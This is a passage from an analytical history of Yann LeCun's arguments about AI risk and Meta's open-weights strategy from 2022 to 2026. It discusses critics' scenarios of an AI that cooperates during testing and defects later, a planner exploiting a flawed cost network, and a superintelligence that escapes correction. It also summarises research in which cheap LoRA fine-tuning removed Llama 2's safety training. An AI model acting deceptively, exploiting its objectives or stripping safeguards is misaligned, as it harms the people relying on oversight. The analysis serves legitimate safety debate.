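The cost module computes the cost of a state s as the sum of two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired. TC, which LeCun calls the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the machine can account for distant consequences without simulating every step. The lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

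Before acting, the machine estimates the current state of the world. The actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module adds up the costs of those states. The actor then adjusts the series to lower the total, and repeats this until it finds no better plan. The machine carries out only the first action or two, then estimates the state again and makes a new plan. Engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

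By 2024 LeCun had divided the objectives into two kinds. A task cost measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail costs, which he described as immutable, penalise unsafe states at every point on the way there. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a hall in one minute by pushing through a crowd, or in three by going around it. If the task cost is the time in minutes and pushing through people adds a guardrail cost of 50, the direct route totals 51 and the detour totals 3, so the robot goes around.

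This would be a real advance on how developers restrain LLMs, mostly by training them further until they tend to refuse bad requests. A user may get around that tendency by rewording a request. LeCun's design checks the predicted consequences of every plan before acting, so clever wording alone should not disable the check. He told TIME that such a system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke its guardrails.

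"Could not" is too strong for a robot that adds up penalties and takes the route with the lowest total. If going around the hall took an hour, that route would total 60 and the route through the crowd 51, so the robot would push through the crowd. Engineers could forbid this instead of penalizing it, but every route through a building carries some small risk to somebody, and a ban on all risk would keep the robot from moving. Somebody has to decide how much harm to accept to avoid a given delay, in every situation the robot will meet.

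The 2022 paper has a related gap. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of immutable drives, but the configurator sets the weights according to the task, so a guardrail given a weight near zero would not restrain the system. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and does not specify how it would choose its subgoals.

An immutable intrinsic cost also fits badly with what LeCun said in 2019, when he listed as common ground that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed objective, so people must be able to change it. The paper requires the intrinsic cost to be closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Each requirement makes sense on its own, but together they mean that the designers have to get the intrinsic cost right before the machine is running.

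LeCun suggests in the paper that a machine might find people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant, but he doesn't explain how to compute any of this. Byrnes says his guess is that engineers would have people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on three questions: whether anyone nearby is happy, whether anyone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. The engineers would then train a neural network on these ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module.

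If the machine strapped people to beds and kept them on a heroin drip, and in their delirium they thanked it, the network would register company, joy and praise, and no pain. Byrnes doesn't claim that this exact outcome is likely, but he argues that the ratings cover ordinary scenes, while a machine able to invent new technology can bring about scenes unlike any in the network's training, where its scores may mean nothing. The planner makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores best, so it can pick a bad plan that the network has mistakenly scored highly. The critic also learns from past experience and can go wrong in the same way.

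LeCun answered that people already know how to write guardrails. He told TIME that they do it whenever they make laws, and he said at Harvard that laws also govern "superhuman entities", presumably meaning companies and other organisations. But legislators write for people who already understand a law's purpose, and they rely on judges to fill the gaps. Even so, companies with good lawyers find loopholes. A legislature can close a loophole later because the company cannot stop it from doing so, but the critics think a superintelligent machine might be able to.

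A LessWrong post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, offers a partial defence. It concedes that nobody can prove LeCun's design safe, but argues that the same is true of training on human feedback and nearly every other practical method. That seems right, and it lowers the claim from "safe by construction" to "no worse than the alternatives". Nor could the design be tested soon, since LeCun expected in his paper that building the system would probably take many years. FAIR released I-JEPA, its first step, in June 2023. I-JEPA is an image model that learns by predicting abstract descriptions of hidden parts of a picture, and it had no guardrails to test.

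### The jet engine

LeCun's favourite comparison was with aircraft. In June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that asking about AI safety today was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. Kahn reports that LeCun also said people "are not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they haven't tested thoroughly in closed environments.

LeCun was arguing against a scenario he attributed to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. In it, somebody switches on a slightly flawed superintelligence and it takes over at once. LeCun told TIME that this was like building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight and hoping for the best. He expected slow progress, with machines as clever as a cat or a dog coming before any that matched people,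 and he expected engineers to correct each generation's faults before they built the next.

In a note inserted into LeCun's answer, TIME's editors pointed out that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made flying safe. Aviation could recover from those crashes because investigators examined the wreckage and manufacturers changed their designs. After a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody would be able to investigate the failure or correct the design.

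LeCun's error formula fits extinction risk better than it fits LLMs, because extinction is by definition unrecoverable. If each of 100 successive systems carried an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would again be 0.37. He would reply that the risk falls with each generation as engineers learn. If it falls fast enough, the overall chance of survival stays high. But the comparison with aviation fails if new capabilities add risk faster than experience removes it.

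Testing in closed environments reduces the danger only if a machine behaves the same way outside. Byrnes warns of an AI that would pass such tests because it cooperates as a means to an end, but would stop cooperating when its situation changes. He also thinks the work should be done in a different order than in aviation. He writes that if biologists proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and spent only a few sentences on whether it would care about people, everyone would want them to stop until they had answered that question.

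A commenter on the LessWrong post about the debate observes that safety from extinction is a public good, which companies tend to undersupply because they pay the whole cost of caution and get only a share of the benefit. LeCun's claim that people are not stupid enough doesn't address this, because a company testing its own AI can take a risk that is sensible for its shareholders but bad for everyone else.

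### Good AI against bad AI

Even a perfectly obedient machine might obey someone who wants to do harm. LeCun replied, "Their Evil AI will be taken down by the Good Guys' AI police." He thought well-intentioned people would have more computing power and better systems, as they usually do in other areas of security.

His best evidence came from Facebook. He told TIME that AI had automatically caught about a quarter of hate speech five years earlier and 95% in the year before the interview. The company's filters improved even though propagandists also had access to AI. However, if the 95% figure is a share of the posts that Facebook removed, it leaves out the posts that nobody caught, and LeCun himself called the system far from perfect.

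The argument that good AI can check bad AI is strong for spam, and probably for much of cybersecurity, where defenders can find and repair flaws first. It is much weaker where the damage is physical and an attacker needs to succeed only once. A filter that misses one hateful post in twenty is still useful, but a defence that missed one engineered pandemic in twenty would be a catastrophe. Defensive AI might speed up the work on a vaccine, but factories would still have to make it and people would still have to receive it while the disease spread.

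The argument also depends on the earlier ones. An AI police force has to be at least as powerful as the machines it fights, so whoever deploys it must already know how to keep a very powerful AI under control. In the same lecture, LeCun said AI platforms must be open source, with shared guardrails. Anyone who can edit a system's code can delete its guardrails, so protection would depend mostly on the AI police.

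### The Munk Debate

LeCun defended most of this case in June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for it.

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first announced a result of 61% to 39%, then corrected it to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

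LeCun's side won the Munk debate under rules that reward the side that gains votes, but almost two-thirds of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the emailed poll, so the three-point gain could easily be noise. Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing cannot show that, since people may have moved in both directions.

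The debate showed how LeCun differed from other skeptics. Mitchell expected AI to remain below the human level for a long time and dismissed the danger as science fiction. LeCun agreed with Bengio and Tegmark that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, but said people would keep it under control. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought LeCun may have benefited from seeming to stand in the middle.

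LeCun put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with extinction by an asteroid, which Tegmark, as a commenter recalls, took to be one in a hundred million. Tegmark's figure for AI was above 10%. None of LeCun's arguments comes close to supporting odds as small as the asteroid figure. To justify them, he would have to be almost certain that engineers will specify the guardrails correctly, that every developer will use them, and that the AI police will never fail. He had demonstrated none of these.

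### If LLMs turn out to be the route

LeCun often conflated his claim about LLMs with his claim about extinction, but he could be wrong about what LLMs can do and right that AI will not destroy humanity, or the other way round. The connection between the claims is also awkward for him, because he agreed that LLMs were unsafe. He said in Paris that people who feared catastrophe had LLMs in mind and were right about the danger, but that LLMs were "also not the future". Kahn also reports his view that LLMs were not controllable and might have no guardrails that users couldn't easily get around.

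On this point LeCun agreed with the people he was criticising. He was calm because he didn't expect anyone to reach superintelligence through LLMs. If somebody does, his premises imply that the system will be hard to control.

The safety of objective-driven AI is then irrelevant, because LeCun's guarantee did not cover LLMs. He wanted systems that were safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and fine-tuning is the main method LLM developers have for making their systems safe. Developers might still combine the two designs, and LeCun listed LLMs that plan according to objectives among the projects under way in 2024. But a guardrail inside such a hybrid would still have to be specified correctly.

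His argument about ambition partly holds. An LLM has no evolutionary past, as he said, but it learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, and he noted that LLMs "mimic behaviors from the training set". Human writing is full of people who scheme, lie and cling to power, so a model that never evolved can still pick up patterns of behaviour that evolution produced.

The AI police would still be needed, but they would also be LLMs, and as hard to control as LeCun believed LLMs to be. Gradual engineering is his strongest argument, since it is sensible to test and correct machines in stages whatever their design. But LeCun had also argued that it was too early to discuss AI safety, comparing it to discussing turbojet safety before the turbojet existed. If LLMs are the equivalent of that engine, they were already in use when he made the comparison, and engineers have much less time to learn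 than he supposed.

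## 2023–2024: open models become Meta's answer to AI risk

LeCun regarded LLMs as a dead end, but he wanted Meta to build one and give it away. The company's earlier attempts had gone badly. According to The New York Times (2023), BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, told people that Donald Trump was still president. Galactica, a model for scientists, wrote a research paper about the history of bears in space when asked to, and Meta shut it down after three days. ChatGPT came out soon afterwards, and Meta had no competing product.

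### How Zuckerberg decided to release Llama

About six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, LeCun came to Meta's headquarters for a routine management meeting. While queuing for lunch with Zuckerberg, he told him that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and work on an assistant that could do things on the internet for its user. He warned that sites like Facebook and Instagram could die out otherwise. At dinner Zuckerberg told him, "I think you're right."

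FAIR's researchers in Paris already had a model nearly ready, called Genesis. When they asked to release it openly, Meta's legal and policy staff objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook and the years of scrutiny that followed the 2016 election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told him that an open approach could attract regulators who were already targeting the company. LeCun, however, had long argued that outside researchers and developers would adopt open technology in large numbers and improve it much faster than Meta could alone. Zuckerberg announced his decision to executives in late January 2023, and Genesis became LLaMA, later written Llama.

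LeCun later gave a different account of how it started. Futurism, drawing on his interview with the Financial Times, reports that Zuckerberg ordered him to develop an LLM and that he agreed on the condition that it be open and free. Neither account is ideal, because the New York Times relied on unnamed people and LeCun was describing his own part. But in both, LeCun pressed for openness and Zuckerberg made the decision. This is the best evidence that LeCun changed what Meta did.

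However, it is evidence only about releases, since none of the objections in the newspaper's account concerned existential risk. The lawyers feared blame and regulation, and LeCun offered a way to catch up with OpenAI.

### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to approved researchers, who could not use them commercially. About 4,000 people outside the company received them, and Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests. Within days somebody posted the model on 4chan, a fringe message board. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to delete.

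Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June that Meta should have known this would happen (U.S. Senate, 2023). They had asked both LLaMA and ChatGPT to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to decline such requests, refused. LLaMA wrote the note because Meta had released a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

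The senators accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but complained that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked whether it had considered keeping the weights on its own computers and letting researchers query the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that the provider can monitor or cut off. They were already treating LeCun's remarks as evidence of the company's intentions, noting that Meta called the spread of LLaMA a leak although LeCun, its chief AI scientist, had said open models were key to Meta's commercial success.

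Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed a commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat. Six weeks later Meta dropped most of the restrictions.

### The extinction statement

A week before the senators wrote, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a single sentence for experts to sign: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did senior people at Microsoft. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* noted that "leaders from Meta have not signed". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that LeCun, unlike Hinton and Bengio, had not signed.

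A missing signature on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is weak evidence of what any one person believed. Zuckerberg may have disagreed with the statement, or may have seen no benefit in signing something his chief AI scientist was ridiculing. But the statement committed nobody to a particular policy, and most of Meta's main rivals supported it. Dawn Song, the Berkeley professor who joined Meta three years later, also signed it.

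OpenAI and Microsoft supported new agencies that would license the training of very large models. According to Kahn, LeCun said at Meta's press event in Paris in June 2023 that the companies behind such proposals wanted to suppress competition from open models and smaller start-ups. Kahn added that it was probably no coincidence that LeCun's own employer was in the open-source camp.

### Llama 2 and the Senate hearing

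Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, this time with weights that almost anyone could download and use commercially. Zuckerberg wrote that "it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open", according to Fortune (2023). Meta also trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests.

The licence excluded companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta gave them permission. That rule affected only a handful of firms, including Meta's largest rivals. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and the rule is one reason why.

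On 19 September LeCun testified before the Senate's intelligence committee. He named safety and access as the two main issues in AI and said sharing current technology openly was one way to address both. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked what he was proposing. LeCun said the government should neither require openness nor regulate it out of existence. He disagreed with people who believed future AI would be too dangerous to be accessible, and said it was both his own view and Meta's policy that "the way to make the technology safe is to actually make it open". The transcript is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024).

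With that answer LeCun presented his own opinion as the company's. His emphasis had changed. He talked to the senators about American leadership, the diffusion of technology and the success of the internet, which also runs on open software, and did not call fears of extinction preposterous. He also expected that within a decade or two an AI assistant would handle everyone's dealings with the digital world, and said that such a store of human knowledge "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous."

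Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, told LeCun that talk of democratising access reminded him of the early social media companies, which had promised to add guardrails afterwards. LeCun replied that the models released so far were basic infrastructure and not particularly useful until someone adapted them to a task. This was a good argument for letting businesses build on them, but it didn't address Warner's worry that people would adapt them to manipulate elections and financial markets.

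Another senator, Martin Heinrich, asked whether Meta's staff could tell in advance if releasing a model was a good idea. LeCun described the precautions for Llama 2:

- Staff removed the most toxic material from the training data.
- A separate group, called Responsible AI, spent thousands of hours trying to make the model produce dangerous output.
- Friendly hackers tested it at the DefCon security conference.
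- Meta offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses.

He added, as he did to TIME, that earlier open models had not caused the harm that critics predicted.

Meta took more precautions with Llama 2 than it had with the first model. But DefCon took place in August 2023, about three weeks after the release, so Meta could use what the hackers found to improve its next model but could not repair the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. In November, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the Responsible AI group and moved most of its members to the generative AI team. Warner also doubted how much testing could show. He said similar tests of the original Facebook would have shown that it brought people together but missed what it later did to some users' mental health.

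### What LeCun had the authority to decide

In his written evidence, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun said that he set research directions, advised Meta on strategy and provided "thought leadership", and that his work there "does not involve developing products or policies". Three times during the hearing, he responded to a question about law or regulation by offering to put the senator in touch with the right people.

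LeCun had argued for Meta's open-model policy and spoke for it, but he did not control it. He was also less close to the models than before. On 27 February 2023, three days after the LLaMA announcement, Zuckerberg said Meta was creating a top-level product group for generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle led it and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. This group, not FAIR, was responsible for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Two of the Paris researchers behind the first LLaMA left that spring to help found Mistral AI, a French company that also released open models.

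FAIR kept its longer-term research, including LeCun's work on world models. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR under Cox as well. LeCun managed neither organisation. He could influence Llama by persuading people, and he had Zuckerberg's attention, but he could not approve or stop a release.

People at Meta who did not work with LeCun also argued for openness. In December 2024 Manohar Paluri, a vice-president in the generative AI group, told a Fortune conference it was "ridiculous for me to think of a world where we enclose AI" and rent out intelligence through an API. By then, Llama was at the core of what Fortune (2024) called "a complete strategic pivot" towards generative AI, two years after people had questioned and sometimes mocked Zuckerberg's bet on virtual reality. Paluri therefore had plenty of reasons to defend open models, whether or not LeCun had influenced him.

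### Lobbying for openness

In October 2023 LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. He accused leading companies that asked for regulation of wanting to capture regulators under the guise of safety, and thought they were arrogant to suggest that only they could develop AI safely. He also repeated his view that the debate about existential risk was premature.

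At the end of the month, LeCun addressed a post to Tegmark, his opponent in the Munk debate. In it he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", as Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported. According to a copy of the post in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, LeCun's own idea of a catastrophe was that "a small number of companies will control AI." He also told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research.

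The post links LeCun's two main opinions. If extinction is a fantasy, limits on open models protect nobody and only concentrate power. He would need a different argument if the risk is real, because the limits might then be justified even though they concentrate power.

On 31 October, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Governments met the next day at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. LeCun signed the statement along with many academics, campaigners and founders of AI companies. The signatories accepted that people can misuse open models but said they can misuse closed ones too, and they rejected the idea that tight corporate control was the only way to prevent large-scale harm. Many of them had no connection with Meta, so the company was joining an existing movement as well as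 promoting its own interests.

On 5 December, Meta and IBM launched their own coalition, the AI Alliance, with more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies. The members promised to develop open models and shared tools for testing safety. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were not among them.

### The fight over California's SB 1047

The first serious threat to Meta's policy was California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care that neither the model nor versions derived from it would cause "critical harm". The term meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological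 weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.

Meta opposed the bill. It wrote to Wiener that developers would hesitate to release open models if they might be liable for what other people did with them. The worry had some basis, because a company that gives away weights cannot supervise the people who modify them. Wiener's amendments reduced the problem by limiting the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled and by making anyone who spent $10 million or more on retraining a model take over responsibility for the result.

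None of the models Meta had released would have come under the bill, so the company was defending its freedom to release the next generation. A common estimate of the operations needed to train an LLM is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1, which Meta released that July, had up to 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 40% of the bill's threshold.

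LeCun objected more broadly in his own posts. He wrote that governments should regulate applications of AI but not research and development, and that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks. His skepticism about risk directly supported Meta's position on the bill. Meta itself focused on liability and the harm to open development, arguments that did not depend on any view about extinction.

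OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, although it would have burdened open developers more than closed ones. Anthropic said, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. The opposition from OpenAI and Google weakens LeCun's claim that the big closed companies were using safety law to shut out competitors, though the claim had some basis in 2023, when OpenAI was calling for licences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that rules based on a model's size and cost could overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous.

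### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg made his own argument in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1, which Meta considered competitive with the best closed models. He had said in January that Meta wanted to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" and make it widely available, according to Nover's *Why Meta opened up*.

Much of Zuckerberg's argument in the letter was similar to LeCun's, including the complaint that closed companies lobby governments against open models. But Zuckerberg also gave two reasons for openness that LeCun had not given the Senate.

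| Reason for openness | LeCun | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of power | A few companies controlling AI would be a catastrophe | Power should not gather in a small number of companies |
| More eyes on flaws | Outsiders find weaknesses and an open community fixes them | Many people can scrutinise a transparent system |
| Common platform | AI will follow the internet's open infrastructure | AI will follow Linux, the open system that overtook closed versions of Unix |
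| Defence against misuse | Good people with AI outnumber bad ones and have more resources | Large institutions with more computing power can check smaller bad actors |
| Independence from rivals | Not part of his Senate case | Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed platform |
| Revenue | Not part of his Senate case | Meta does not sell access to models, so giving them away costs it little |

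Zuckerberg's desire for independence came from Meta's experience with mobile phones. Meta reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and Zuckerberg resented the limits Apple had put on what his company could build. If AI assistants became the next way for people to use the internet, he did not want to depend on OpenAI for one.

Meta could give its models away because it makes most of its money from advertising, whereas a company that charges for access, as OpenAI does, loses customers if they can run the same model elsewhere. Free models could even help Meta by lowering the price that rivals can charge. David Evan Harris, who had managed responsible AI research at Meta before moving to Berkeley, told Nover that openness also "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta". The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that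 others suspected Meta had come late to AI and hoped to disrupt the market by offering a powerful model for free.

LeCun knew about the commercial benefits, as the senators had noticed, but he usually stressed culture and democracy. Quartz quotes him saying that open platforms would allow "more diversity in languages, cultures, value systems". That argument gives a company reason to stay open even when openness is expensive. Zuckerberg's two extra reasons, by contrast, would weaken if Meta began to sell access to its models, or if it got so far ahead that rivals had more to learn from Llama than Meta had to gain from outside help.

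LeCun called the idea of accidentally losing control of a superintelligence preposterous. Zuckerberg classed such scenarios as unintentional harm, along with everyday mistakes like bad medical advice, and argued that open systems should be safer because more people can examine them. He did not have to say whether the scenario was plausible, so readers who took extinction seriously could accept the letter's reasoning, at least in form, and those who thought it absurd had nothing to object to. This was a better argument for a company to use than LeCun's, because Meta would not have to retract it if opinion about the risk changed.

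### The safety of open weights

Critics of Meta's policy mainly pointed out that once weights are released, nobody can recall them and anyone with modest skill can remove their safeguards.

Removing safeguards takes only a little further training. A layer of an LLM multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, W. In the largest Llama 2 model, many of these grids have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows, the training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, about 0.2% as many as W contains.

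In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish describe undoing the safety training of Llama 2's chat models by fine-tuning them, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The 70-billion-parameter model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two sets of test questions, and it did about as well as before on tests of general ability. Meta's testers had spent thousands of hours on the models, but their work gave little protection against anyone willing to repeat the fine-tuning.

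The experiment did not show that the altered model could do serious damage. A model that complies with a request for help with a biological weapon may still provide nothing useful. Zuckerberg relied on this distinction in his letter, where he wrote that LLMs learn from information already on the internet, so the right test is whether a model helps someone do more harm than a quick search would. That test is sensible for Llama 2, but it has to be repeated for every stronger model. The good record of earlier models, which LeCun cited to the Senate, is weak evidence of how a stronger one will perform on it.

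Meta also replied that closed models are less secure than they look. Their users find ways around the safeguards, and Zuckerberg argued that a hostile state could steal the weights anyway. Warner conceded part of this at the hearing, saying that it had taken very little effort to get past ChatGPT's safeguards and that this was an argument for letting more outsiders test models. But when a user finds a way around the safeguards, OpenAI can change the model for everyone the same day, while people who have downloaded Llama do not have to install a fix.

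Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified beside LeCun, agreed that openness suited basic architecture, like the protocols that carry internet traffic, but was less convinced that it suited specific powerful models. An API lets researchers study a model while its developer decides who may use it. Ding also recommended a proposal by Toby Shevlane, a researcher at DeepMind, for developers to let outsiders examine a model at several stages of training, before any decision about releasing it.

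Meta's licence was supposed to give it some control by banning various harmful uses. Harris told Nover that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement", which might restrain Google but not a criminal or a foreign army. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its rules. The model was small and old, so the incident probably gave China little, but it showed that Meta could not stop people who ignored the licence.

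The American government sided with Meta for the time being. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department in October 2023 to study models with widely available weights, and in July 2024 the department concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That was a reasonable judgement for the models of 2024. The harder problem is that a company can't take back a model's weights once it has released them, so it has to judge the model's dangers correctly beforehand. If Meta waited, researchers and small companies would go without the model in the meantime, but Meta could still release it later.

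In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities changed in a way that made doing so irresponsible. LeCun had similarly told the Senate that not "every model can or should be open", without saying which ones he would keep closed. In July 2025, a year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

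## 2025: a new division, new leaders and LeCun's departure

By the time Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, he had put new people in charge of its AI work. That much turnover is a fair test of imprinting. If Meta's skepticism about existential risk depended on LeCun and his recruits, the company was likely to lose it in 2025 or soon after.

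### Pineau's exit and Llama 4

Joelle Pineau, the director of FAIR, announced her resignation in early April without naming a replacement, Fortune reported. She was the manager most closely associated with Meta's open Llama models, and the company was due to hold its first LlamaCon, a conference named after them, on 29 April.

Former employees told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" because Meta favoured commercial teams over long-term research. According to Smith, more than half of the researchers who wrote the original Llama paper had left within months of its publication. LeCun was more cheerful, calling the moment "a new beginning", according to TipRanks. He said the focus would be on advanced machine intelligence, his name for AI that understands the physical world, remembers and plans. His 2022 paper had set out roughly the same programme.

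Meta released Llama 4 the same month. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, describes its reception as lukewarm, and critics accused the company of gaming benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. LeCun largely confirmed the accusation in an interview that the Financial Times published in January 2026. Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing the best version for each benchmark can produce a set of scores that no single model achieved.

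Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, had earlier attributed outsiders' trouble in reproducing the results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle News. LeCun's version is probably second-hand, since he said he had almost nothing to do with the company's LLMs after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also raising money for a start-up based on the idea that LLMs are a dead end. Still, he was admitting something that embarrassed his employer, and his account explains the gap in scores better than differences between cloud services would.

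LeCun and Zuckerberg drew different lessons from the failure. LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg had pressed the generative AI group to move faster and that communication broke down. He said the group passed over FAIR's new ideas for ones that were "essentially safe and proved", where "safe" meant unadventurous.

Zuckerberg blamed the way he had built the team. He said in September 2026 that the aftermath of Llama 4 had been the scariest moment, because he had thought Meta was on track and it wasn't. According to 龙, in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he had organised the work as he would for Instagram's recommendations or advertising, with hundreds or thousands of people working in parallel. He now thought training an LLM required a small team working closely together.

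LeCun's and Zuckerberg's diagnoses may both be right. LeCun's implied that Meta should listen to FAIR, but Zuckerberg's implied that it needed a new team, and he had the authority to create one.

### Scale AI and the memo of 30 June

Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice soon after the release, including Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with labelled training data. Zuckerberg recalled that their first call lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

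In June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and Wang moved to Meta. The deal took only five or six weeks, according to 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with Wang.

On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff he was creating Meta Superintelligence Labs and making Wang the company's first chief AI officer. The division included FAIR, a new lab for the next generation of models, and the teams that built Meta's models and AI products. Goldman obtained the memo for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (2025). In it, Zuckerberg called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation". Goldman pointed out that Wang was not a computer scientist and that Meta's AI researchers might not welcome the choice.

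Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub, joined to lead work on AI products. He had sat on a Meta advisory group for a year and had long invested in Scale. The memo also named eleven researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home".

Some of Meta's offers were rumoured to be worth $100 million. Zuckerberg didn't dispute that he was paying a great deal, but he told The Information that the cost was small compared with the company's investment in data centres. Even if all eleven had received $100 million, the total would have been $1.1 billion, about 1.5% of the $72.2 billion that Meta spent on capital projects in 2025.

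Zuckerberg had a reason to put "superintelligence" in the division's name whatever he thought of the danger. When news of the lab came out, Fortune (2025) observed that pursuing superintelligence had become an increasingly common way for leading AI companies to attract talent. His memo is better evidence of his views. In 2016 he had said that nobody was anywhere near understanding how intelligence works, and now he wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". That removed one common ground for risk skepticism, the belief that such machines were too remote to worry about, but it did not affect the other main ground, the belief that people will be able to control them.

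### How Zuckerberg and Wang chose people

Zuckerberg and Wang described their approach in October 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode notes refer to their decision "to execute a complete talent reboot" (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*).

According to Witman, the first two principles in Wang's memo of April 2025 were talent density and a willingness to start from scratch. Talent density is the average ability of a team's members. Adding a good researcher to an outstanding team increases its output in theory, but it lowers the average and gives everyone another colleague to keep informed. A team of 50 people contains 1,225 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 1,000 contains 499,500.

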